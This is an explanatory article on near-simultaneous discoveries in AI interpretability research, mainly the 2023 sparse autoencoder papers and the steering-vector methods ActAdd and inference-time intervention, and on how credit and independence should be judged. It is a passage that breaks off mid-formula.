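# Simultaneous discovery of AI alignment methods and what it says about credit

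## What simultaneous discovery means, and the ideas the cases rely on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Several of its methods have more than one discoverer. For example, two groups described the use of sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person can label, within about a month of each other in the autumn of 2023. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who had ties to EleutherAI and Apollo Research, two organisations outside the large AI companies, described the method in September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, a large AI company, described it on 4 October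 in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

Pairs like this can help people who recruit or fund alignment researchers judge whether finding a method required a particular discipline, such as neuroscience, or whether any competent person who was looking could have found it. They also matter to people who give out citations and jobs and have to decide what a discoverer deserves when someone else was a few weeks behind.

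### Multiple discovery and priority

A multiple discovery is a result that two or more people or teams reach without copying one another. The sociologist Robert Merton shortened the phrase to "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he included both near-simultaneous discoveries and results found again years later by someone who didn't know of the first. A discovery made only once is a singleton. That label is always a little provisional, because a team that sees its result published by others may drop its own paper, and outsiders then know of only one of the two discoverers.

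Machine learning researchers use the looser term "concurrent work" for papers that appear close together in time, whether or not the teams influenced each other. Two concurrent papers may be a multiple discovery, or the second team may have heard a talk by the first.

Priority is the claim to have been first. A person can be first to have an idea, to write it down or to publish it, and who was first in the best-known multiple discovery in science depends on which of these is meant. Charles Darwin opened his first notebook on species in July 1837. In October 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that disease, famine and war hold human numbers down, and saw that the same pressure among animals and plants would preserve favourable variations and destroy the rest. He wrote a sketch of the theory in 1842 and a fuller one in 1844, showed the latter to his friend the botanist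 Joseph Hooker, and published neither. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist travelling in the Moluccas, was ill with fever when he thought of Malthus, whom he had read about twelve years earlier. Within hours he had the same theory. He spent three evenings writing it out and posted it to Darwin, who wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell on 18 June, "So all my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed." Both men left accounts of the moment they thought of the theory, which *The Darwin-Wallace Letters of 1858* reprints with their correspondence.

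As a compromise, Hooker and Lyell sent extracts from Darwin's manuscripts to the Linnean Society of London together with Wallace's essay, and all of them were read there on 1 July. In their covering letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society* (30 June 1858), they wrote that the two men had conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another". Darwin had the idea almost twenty years before Wallace, but the two published together. Following a note of Darwin's own, Hooker and Lyell dated his first sketch to 1839, but later scholars showed that the pages once thought to be that sketch come from 1842. The error didn't change the order in this case because Darwin was many years ahead either way, but an error in a date can reverse the order when the gap is three weeks.

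In October 1858 Wallace wrote to Hooker that he considered himself "a favoured party", because the custom until then had been to give all the merit to the first discoverer and little or none to someone who made the same discovery independently "a few years or a few hours later". The question of how to divide credit for near-simultaneous discoveries therefore dates back to at least 1858.

### Four degrees of independence

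It is unclear how independent Darwin and Wallace were, because they had corresponded and had read many of the same books. In *To Alfred Russel Wallace* (1 May 1857), Darwin told Wallace that they "thought much alike", that he had been working on species for twenty years, and that he had a "distinct & tangible idea" about the causes of variation which he could not explain in a letter. Wallace therefore knew that Darwin had a theory, though the letter did not explain it. Historians have argued over whether a further letter, of December 1857, reached Wallace before he posted the essay. Both men knew Malthus, Lyell's geology and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges*, an earlier book on the history of species. Macmillan's *In Darwin's Shadow*, a textbook account, adds that Wallace had eagerly read Darwin's travel book.

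So a plain yes or no will not do, even for the textbook case. Four degrees of independence are enough to sort the cases in alignment research, running from the most independent to the least:

- The teams share nothing but the general literature. Both know the standard papers of their field, and no single item set them both off.
- The teams share a common precursor: an earlier paper, post or dataset that both built on.
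- The teams were in contact before publication. They commented on each other's drafts, say, or passed code across.
- The teams share members.

When several of these descriptions fit a pair of teams, the safest label is the least independent one. By that rule, Darwin and Wallace are a case of contact. It also helps to note what the parties told each other, since learning that a theory exists reveals much less than learning the theory itself. Distinguishing a common precursor from general literature takes some judgment too. Thousands of people had read Malthus, but his essay counts as a precursor because Darwin and Wallace both credited it with prompting their theories.

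How independent two teams were affects what a second discovery is evidence of. If they shared only the general literature, then without one team, the other would still have published the method at about the same time. If both built on one earlier post, their agreement shows only that several people were able to take the last step, not how soon someone else would have written the post. If the teams were in contact, removing one might have slowed the other down or sent it in a different direction. Two papers with an author in common may be a single discovery published twice.

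People easily skip this step, as the 2023 pair shows. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a blog post by a co-author of the Cunningham paper, traces both teams' work to one interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, although its author did not know how directly Anthropic had drawn on that report. A commenter called this a case of multiple discovery and concluded that "no one team is critical", so anyone who wanted to slow such research would have to stop every team. That may be right about the two teams that finished the work, but it doesn't follow for Sharkey, Braun and Millidge.

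### Three claims about a discipline

Asking whether a discipline was necessary for a method mixes three separate claims, and people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

One claim is that nobody could have reached the method without the discipline's ideas. A team's use of an idea is weak support for this, because there may have been another route. The support is stronger if every team that arrived independently used the same idea, and a single team that managed without it refutes the claim. Bricken and colleagues connect their work to compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, and to theories of neural coding from neuroscience. This shows that ideas from other fields were relevant, but leaves open whether the method depended on them.

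A different claim is that the discovery needed someone trained in the discipline, meaning someone who had taken a degree or worked in it beforehand. This claim can be false even when the discovery did need the discipline's ideas, because people can get those ideas from books. Darwin and Wallace both credited a work of political economy in their discovery of natural selection, but neither was a political economist, and Darwin had picked the book up "for amusement". The discovery didn't need a university education either, since Wallace, unlike the Cambridge-educated Darwin, had gone to night school and earned his living as a builder and railway surveyor. One discoverer without the training is enough to disprove such a claim, provided they worked independently of the people who had it.

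The remaining claim is that a trained person made the discovery come sooner. This is the most modest of the three claims, and probably the one most defenders of a discipline would settle for. It is also the hardest to test, because an untrained person who made the same discovery might have made it later than a trained person would. Multiple discoveries help by putting a limit on the time saved. If a team without any neuroscientists independently found a method one month after a team full of them, then the neuroscientists brought the method forward by a month at most. If the slower team had seen the faster team's drafts, the time saved could be much larger. If both teams had neuroscientists, the gap between them doesn't measure what neuroscience contributed.

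All of this requires knowing what each researcher was trained in, and a paper's title page seldom includes that. The affiliations on the Cunningham paper show where its authors worked in 2023, but we can't infer from them what the authors had studied.

### Activations, layers and directions

Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors, and swapping activations between two runs of a model are three of the methods that alignment teams found more than once. All three operate directly on the numbers inside a language model. A language model is a program that takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and predicts what comes next. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that it updates in a series of steps called layers. The numbers it computes while processing a text are its activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

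In a toy model with two layers and a list of only two numbers, the token "Paris" might enter as (1, 0). The first layer takes that list as input, computes (1, 2) and adds it to the list, which becomes (2, 2). The second layer takes (2, 2), computes (1, −1) and adds that, leaving (3, 1), which the model uses to make its prediction. This running list is the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Real models have longer lists and more layers. The two that Cunningham and colleagues studied, both tiny by present standards, have 512 numbers and 6 layers, and 1,024 numbers and 24 layers.

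Two numbers can also serve as the coordinates of an arrow on a sheet of paper. A direction in activation space is an arrow of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives how far the activation (3, 1) points in that direction: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If that direction stood for "this text is about France", then 2.6 would be the strength of the France signal. Adding five times the direction to the activation gives (6, 5) and raises the France signal by five, to 7.6. The same arithmetic works with 512 numbers, although nobody can draw the arrow.

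Some activations are outside the residual stream, in a block of neurons inside each layer. Each neuron computes one number. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues analyzed had 512 neurons in that block and a residual stream of 128 numbers.

### Features and superposition

Examining one neuron at a time often fails to show what a model is doing, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Many of them now think the better unit is the feature, a property of the text that the model represents as a direction in its activations, which need not line up with any single neuron.

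Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, the two-number model can represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The readings along the three directions are then 2 for A and −1 for each of the others, so discarding negative readings recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present with strength 2, the activation is about (1, 1.74), and the readings for A and B are each about 1, which identifies the right pair but at half strength. If all three are present with strength 2, they cancel to (0, 0) and none can be recovered. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

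An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, had shown that small networks learn such arrangements when the features are sparse. But superposition does not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that can only be on or off, in text where one of four mutually exclusive features is always present and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model's average prediction error is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the error falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues also take no position on whether a model is in some basic sense made of features, or whether features are a convenient description that people impose afterwards.

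If the hypothesis is roughly right, finding out what a model is representing means running the triangle example backwards, using the activations to work out both the directions and which few of them were active each time. Mathematicians knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before language models existed. Part of it, finding the active features when the directions are already known, is NP-hard in its exact form, meaning that no known procedure solves every instance quickly. A sparse autoencoder is an approximate way of doing sparse dictionary learning. The set-up has changed little since 2023. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still starts with an activation vector from one fixed layer, turns it into a much longer list with only a few active entries, and rebuilds the original vector from that list.

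## Sparse autoencoders for language models, 2021 to 2023

Other researchers had spent several years breaking language model activations into sparse combinations of directions before the two 2023 teams published. Judging what the two teams added, and how independently they did so, requires knowing which steps were public by then and who had been talking to whom.

### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder gives every feature in a dictionary a score for the activation at hand, and the decoder uses those scores to rebuild the activation. Between them is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Cunningham and colleagues used the simplest version:

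c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the activation, and each row of the matrix M is one feature's direction. Multiplying M by x measures how far the activation points in each direction. Adding b, which holds one offset per feature, and applying the ReLU gives the scores c. A negative offset acts as a threshold that the measurement must exceed for the feature's score to be above zero. The decoder computes Mᵀc, which multiplies each direction by its score and adds the results to give x̂, the reconstructed activation.

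For the triangle of features A, B and C with all offsets at zero, the ReLU sets the activation (2, 0)'s two negative readings to zero, leaving scores of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then reconstructs the activation exactly, as 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0).

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. The autoencoder starts with arbitrary ones, and training adjusts them over millions of activations to reduce a loss with two parts:

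loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the scores multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses. The penalty is needed because many sets of scores can give an equally good copy. The directions of A, B and C add up to zero, so 3A + 1B + 1C also rebuilds (2, 0) exactly, but its scores add up to 5, while the first solution's add up to 2. With α at 0.1 the losses are 0.5 and 0.2, so training favours the solution with a single active feature. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every direction, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller scores.

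Training the sparse autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged and requires no labelled data. Afterwards, researchers look at the texts that give a feature its highest scores and try to describe what those texts have in common.

### From word vectors to a transformer

Researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in word vectors before the alignment teams took up the method. The idea behind it dates at least to 1997, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked, in a paper on sparse coding, whether the brain's primary visual cortex represents images with a few active elements out of a large set. Language researchers later applied the same mathematics to word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that stand for words. According to Bricken and colleagues, Faruqui's and Arora's teams found structure in word embeddings with sparse coding, Zhang's team did so with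 dictionary learning, and Subramanian's team used a sparse autoencoder. One such decomposition splits the vector for "apple" into 0.22 of a mobile-phones-and-IT component, 0.16 of a fruit component, 0.09 of a dessert component and some others.

A word embedding is the same wherever the word occurs. Inside a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the numbers representing a word also depend on the words around it. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun extended sparse coding to this harder case. They collected activations from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and learned one dictionary for all of them.

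In the earliest layer, one of Yun and colleagues' features responded to "left" in every sense, but by layer 4 it responded almost only when the word meant "departed". They then used this feature's activation alone to decide whether "left" was a verb in a set of hand-labelled sentences. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained for the task and 94.1% for an older tagging program. The result shows that the approach can find something meaningful, but one word and a hand-picked feature are weak evidence about the typical feature.

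Yun and colleagues found the scores for each activation with FISTA, an algorithm that improves its answer over many small steps. A sparse autoencoder produces its scores in a single pass, which is cruder but needs much less computation when there are billions of activations to process. Accounts differ on the size of the 2021 dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call it undercomplete, meaning that it had fewer directions than the activation has numbers, but Yun and colleagues say it typically had more. If Yun and colleagues are right, their paper had already looked for more features than dimensions inside a transformer, and the 2023 papers were first at less.

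The 2021 paper lacked a theory of why a network would have more features than dimensions. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* supplied one in September 2022. It also listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, use dictionary learning to separate the features in ordinary models, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues write that Anthropic explored all three. Their experiments with the first approach persuaded them that it would not work, because neurons can stay polysemantic even without superposition.

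### The interim report of December 2022

Anthropic's paper prompted work elsewhere within three months. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who then worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested whether the simplest form of sparse coding would recover features in superposition, using artificial data so that they could check the answer.

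They first chose random directions, twice as many as there were numbers in each activation. They then built artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time, making some directions more common than others and some likely to occur together. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations without giving it the directions. To measure how well it recovered them, they found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged how closely the pairs aligned.

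The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This slightly surprised Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who had thought it might rebuild the activations well while using the wrong directions. It worked for values of α across almost a tenfold range and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Above all, they wanted people to know that no elaborate sparse coding algorithm was needed, at least on toy data.

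Their attempt on a real language model went less well. The true directions in a real model are unknown, so they had worked out three indirect signs that the settings were right, such as the point at which features that never activate begin to appear. On a small six-layer transformer, the signs did not behave as they had on the toy data. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different features, and even the largest dictionary had no inactive features. They very tentatively estimated that a model with 256 numbers in its residual stream held over 100,000 features, and warned that extracting them might take more compute than training the model. Bricken and colleagues later described this transformer as having one layer, but the report gives six.

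By the end of 2022 the method was public, with good evidence that it worked on artificial data but unclear evidence that it worked on language models. The two 2023 papers supplied clearer evidence for language models. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith publicly replicated the result on artificial data by June 2023, and Smith soon reported readable features in a six-layer model, including one for the dollar sign in typeset mathematics. Cunningham then used an automated test to compare such features with neurons, before the group gathered its results into the September paper.

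### The two 2023 papers compared

In October 2023, Robert Huben, a co-author of the September paper, compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The table below combines his comparison with details from the papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public models with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer model built for the study |
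| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers | A block of 512 neurons inside the layer |
| Tokens used to train the autoencoder | About 10 million | About 8 billion |
| Weights of encoder and decoder | Tied (the same directions) | Untied (separate directions) |
| Dead features | Left alone | Reset four times during training |
| Test of interpretability | Automated scores | Automated scores and a human judge |
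| Test of effect on the model | Swapping features on a name-completion task, removing single features | Removing features, holding them at a high value |

The largest difference is in scale. Anthropic trained on roughly 800 times as many tokens, and Bricken and colleagues found that more data made the features look sharper. But Cunningham and colleagues also found readable features, using autoencoders they could train in under an hour on one graphics processor. The discovery did not need the resources of a large company, although the smaller team received computing from the cloud provider CoreWeave and credits from OpenAI for the automated scoring.

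The formulas above use tied weights, meaning the same directions both detect a feature and rebuild the activation. That is why, in the triangle, the activation (1, 1.74) gave A and B only half their true strength of 2. An encoder free to use other directions can detect A with (1, 0.575) and B with (0, 1.15). It then scores both at 2, and still gets A, B and C right when they occur alone. However, it misses A when A and C occur together, so it helps only if A and B occur together more often than A and C do.

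Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder directions of related features in their trained autoencoders tilted away from one another, which reduced false readings. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication they published alongside the paper, found that a feature's encoder and decoder directions typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Cunningham and colleagues preferred tied weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to also define it, and because tying halves memory use.

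Whether to tie the weights depends partly on the choice of layer. Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss from tied weights on the residual stream, but on the neurons inside the layers, untied weights kept more features alive. In some of their dictionaries for these neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to interpret. Training cannot improve a dead feature, because it never activates. Anthropic, which worked on neurons throughout, dealt with this by pointing each dead feature at an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most, 168 features still ended up dead and another 292 almost never activated.

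Both teams scored their features with a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. One language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. A model then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the feature will respond to each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. In one of the September dictionaries, the first five features scored between −0.11, for a feature with a vague description about actions performed by a subject or object, and 0.57, for a feature that mostly responded to the number 5. On average, the features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage was greatest in the early layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

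Anthropic also had a human judge score 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Out of 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the judge couldn't even guess what it represented, and the median feature sample scored 12. The gap is large, but all the scores came from one person, who was also an author of the paper.

Both groups also tested whether the features affect what the model does. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, whom the model has to name. They replaced Bob with another name, ran the model again, and copied some of the feature scores from that run into the original one. Shifting the model's prediction took fewer such changes with their features than with a standard statistical decomposition. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13%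 of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When they held the feature at its highest value, a model that had been counting from 1 to 10 began to write Arabic.

Neither team's autoencoders captured everything in the layers they studied. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary kept 79% of the benefit the neurons gave to the model's predictions, and cautioned that this figure probably overstates how well the method works.

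Both papers report that a sparse autoencoder finds directions in a language model that people can understand better than neurons. The papers otherwise complement each other. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer model, which is unusually easy to analyse, and cited the September work on deeper models as a reason to think their findings would generalise. They also studied individual features more closely and used a second model, trained from a different random start, as a check. The Arabic feature appeared in both models, and its two versions had a correlation of 0.91.

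### How independent the teams were

Bricken and colleagues call Cunningham's project a "parallel investigation by our colleagues" and say that the interim reports behind it explored sparse autoencoders independently. They also credit Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on dictionary learning, and on the sparse autoencoder in particular, while Anthropic was trying it as one of several approaches. Huben was unsure how directly Anthropic had followed the December 2022 report, but believed that each team was pleasantly surprised to learn what the other was doing.

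The acknowledgements and a curriculum vitae reduce Huben's uncertainty. Conjecture's December report thanks Trenton Bricken, later first author of the Anthropic paper, for comments. According to *Trenton Bricken CV*, he was then a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood centre for theoretical neuroscience, and he joined Anthropic in January 2023 to work on "disentangling superposition using sparse coding". By June 2023 he had replicated the report's toy experiment at Anthropic. The Anthropic paper's statement of contributions credits him with first implementing sparse autoencoders there and arguing for them. So Bricken had read the Conjecture report, probably in draft, before he joined Anthropic.

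Conjecture also drew on Bricken's work. An appendix to its report tests a finding from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, that autoencoders trained to remove noise from their inputs become sparse without a sparsity penalty. The finding held up on the toy data, but Conjecture kept the L1 penalty because it was easier to tune. Bricken had his own reasons to think about sparse autoencoders, so it's hard to say how much the report influenced him.

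The 2023 teams also read each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, for feedback on an earlier version. Bricken and colleagues thank Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Aidan Ewart, four of the September paper's five authors, for detailed comments. Both teams also thank Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing.

The two 2023 teams are a case of contact, since the rule is to use the least independent label that fits, and they also shared a precursor. The September team and the Conjecture team are even more closely linked, because Sharkey co-wrote the interim report and then supervised and co-wrote the September paper. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed the sparse autoencoder for this purpose, and two teams who knew their work then showed that it worked on language models, so the three publications should not be counted as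 three discoveries.

That second step may still be a multiple discovery. Comments on a nearly finished draft probably change the writing more than the experiments, and the two papers differ so much in model, layer and training procedure that neither looks like a copy of the other. But the acknowledgements are undated, so it is unclear how early each team knew of the other's results. The few weeks between the papers are therefore weak evidence about how long either team would have needed on its own.

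Anthropic might have taken the first step, settling on the sparse autoencoder, without the interim report. Toy Models had already named dictionary learning, and several of the Anthropic authors had run early experiments with both classical algorithms and autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the autoencoder that don't depend on Conjecture. It could handle very large datasets, and it was weak enough that any features it found were likely to be ones the model could use itself. A more powerful algorithm might have found features the model couldn't use. In a later comment, Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by "0.1 to 4 counterfactual months". This is one person's guess about his own work, but he had reason to give a higher number if he thought the others were far behind.

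The separate lines of work have since merged. Sharkey and Joshua Batson, a core contributor at Anthropic, were among the many researchers who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field.

### What the authors had trained in

Sparse coding has roots in neuroscience, so this case is a natural one for asking whether neuroscientists were necessary. Bricken is the author whose background is clearest. At Duke University he designed his own degree, "Minds and Machines", which covered computer science, neuroscience, statistics and biology. He then began a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard, where he studied how closely deep learning and the brain resemble each other, and spent about four months at the Redwood centre with Olshausen and others before joining Anthropic. His dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*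 (2025), treats sparsity as a principle that brains and AI systems share, and its fourth chapter is the Anthropic paper. Although his doctorate is in biology, much of his research before the discovery was neuroscience.

Olshausen worked in neuroscience long before 2021. His paper with Field is about the visual cortex, and the 2021 transformer paper lists him at the Redwood centre. The subject of his degree is not established, but his work counts as training in the sense used here. He also connects several of the steps, since he co-wrote the first of the transformer papers, hosted Bricken at Berkeley, co-wrote Bricken's paper about noise and sparsity, and commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper.

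It is not established what the other researchers had studied. The papers list affiliations for Cunningham, Ewart, Smith and Sharkey, and none for Huben, but do not include what any of them had studied. They also do not include this for Braun, Millidge or Bricken's fellow core contributors at Anthropic.

The claim that the method needed ideas from neuroscience has some support, since Conjecture's report and the September paper both cite Olshausen and Field. But the Conjecture report also cites work by Chen and by Donoho, from statistics and signal processing, and it cites a data analysis textbook for a proof that an L1 penalty can recover the true features. Someone could plausibly have reached the same autoencoder through that literature without reading about the visual cortex.

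It is harder to judge whether the discovery needed someone trained in neuroscience. Anthropic's account describes Bricken as the method's first advocate there, which suggests that his background helped that team. The Conjecture team published before Bricken joined Anthropic and may have managed without a neuroscientist, but it received comments from him, and we don't know what its members had trained in, so it isn't clear evidence either way. Because we don't know their training, we also can't use the gap between the two 2023 papers to put an upper limit on the time a neuroscientist might have saved.

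### The method's standing in 2025 and 2026

The amount of credit to divide depends on how good the method turned out to be, and the 2023 papers already contained some reasons for doubt. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their language model's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. The resulting features had a higher median score on the automated interpretability test than those from the real model.

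The scrambled model scored well because it produced many features that respond to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and these are easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the real model's scored higher, and the human judge also preferred the real model. Another test asked whether a feature's description could pick out the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the real model's features and 50%, or chance, for the scrambled model's. So the method does pick up something the model has learned, but a high automated score doesn't prove it. This matters for the September paper, whose main evidence on interpretability was a score of this kind. However, its baselines came from the same trained model, and its name-swapping experiment did not rely on the scores.

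It is also unclear whether there is one right set of features. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 features to 4,096, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to encoded text that decodes into ordinary characters. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no natural stopping point, and took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

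Sharkey reviewed the December 2022 report a year or more later and thought that sparse autoencoders would probably stay central to the field. But he thought their features were probably too fine-grained and might not be the ones the model itself relies on, and that the method did not automatically explain how features interact. He also expected the L1 penalty to make the measured strengths of features systematically too low. A reader replied with an example in which a single feature has a true strength of 2 and the penalty's weight, α, is 1. A measured strength of 2 has no error but a penalty of 2, for a loss of 2. A measured strength of 1.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a loss of 1.75. Training therefore settles on 1.5, which is below the true strength.

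Researchers have since extended the method and criticized it. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in May 2024, according to the reference list of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). Others redesigned the autoencoder, and such work continues in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). Its references include two 2025 papers that challenge the method in their titles. One is a case study questioning whether sparse autoencoders are useful at all, and the other, by Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose, claims that transcoders beat them for interpretability. A transcoder is a closely related model that learns to predict a layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to copy its input. If transcoders prove better, the 2023 papers will look more like an intermediate step than the finished tool,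 though transcoders kept the sparse dictionary.

Sparse autoencoders are now used for much more than their discoverers intended. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, lists papers that use them to make models refuse requests, remove specific knowledge from models, choose training data and improve document search. Most of these uses need only features that work well enough for the task, so they could succeed even if the features aren't the units the model computes with.

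## Steering vectors, 2022 to 2023

Bricken and colleagues needed an autoencoder trained on billions of tokens to find the direction that made a model write Arabic. Five months earlier, in May 2023, Alexander Turner and four colleagues had described a way to find directions that change what a model writes using far less computation. They ran the model on two short prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They published this on an online forum for alignment researchers, and in June a team at Harvard released a closely related method. Both teams built on research going back to work on word vectors and pictures of faces, so readers disagreed about how much was new.

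### Activation addition

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations while it runs, to change what it writes. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call their method for making steering vectors "activation addition", or ActAdd. The paper came out in August, and its forum announcement, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, describes it as a full write-up of the earlier work on GPT-2 with a few systematic tests added.

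The researcher first chooses two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The model processes each one, and the researcher records the residual stream just before a chosen layer, the injection layer. Subtracting the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording gives the steering vector. The model then processes the prompt that the researcher wants to influence. At the injection layer, the researcher adds the steering vector, multiplied by a number called the injection coefficient, and the remaining layers run as usual:

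h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation for the new prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the recorded activations for "Love" and "Hate", and c is the coefficient. In a model with only two numbers in its residual stream, "Love" might give (3, 1) and "Hate" (1, 2), so the steering vector would be (2, −1). With a coefficient of 5, an activation of (4, 3) becomes (14, −2), without any training.

The researcher also has to decide which tokens' activations to modify. In the May experiments, Turner's team usually started at the front of the prompt. "Love" is one token in GPT-2, but "Hate" is two, "H" and "ate", so they padded "Love" with a space to match the lengths. Every text also starts with the same marker token, whose activations cancel out in the subtraction. When they steered the prompt "I hate you because", the vector therefore changed the activations only at "I" and "hate".

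They multiplied this vector by 5 and added it before layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. Without steering, the model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked the best of 30 attempts for this example because they wanted a striking contrast without swearing, and the best of three for their other examples.

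The team spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French, without success. Adding "Love" with a coefficient of 10 and subtracting nothing produced text that was not very loving, and the team concluded that paired prompts work better. One reader then ran a blind trial on himself, comparing "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate", both at a coefficient of 5. He could hardly tell them apart, so it is unclear how much the subtraction matters.

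To test whether a steering vector just has the same effect as an extra word in the prompt, the team compared a "weddings" vector with putting the word "weddings" at the start of a text. Both made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings, but only the extra word made it worse at predicting sentences about shipping. A random vector of about the same size as a typical steering vector hardly changed the model's writing, so a vector's direction matters, not just its size.

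In the paper's more systematic tests, a wedding vector injected at the best layer got GPT-2-XL to mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% normally. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive text, steering lowered the OPT model's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made its text less fluent. For LLaMA-3, a newer model that was less toxic to begin with, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering a topic is evidently easier than steering something as diffuse as toxicity.

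### Inference-time intervention

The Harvard team's paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), started from a gap between the information in a model's activations and the answers the model gives. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to tempt people and models into repeating popular misconceptions, such as the belief that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. A classifier that read the activations of LLaMA-7B could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave true answers.

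Li and colleagues' method intervenes on attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the residual stream. They turned the questions and answers into 5,918 pairs, each labelled true or false, ran LLaMA-7B on them and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from that head's output alone. They used four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

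They kept only the heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they averaged the outputs for true answers and the outputs for false answers, and took the direction from the second average to the first. Whenever the model writes a new token, the method adds a shift to each chosen head's output:

x′ = x + ασθ

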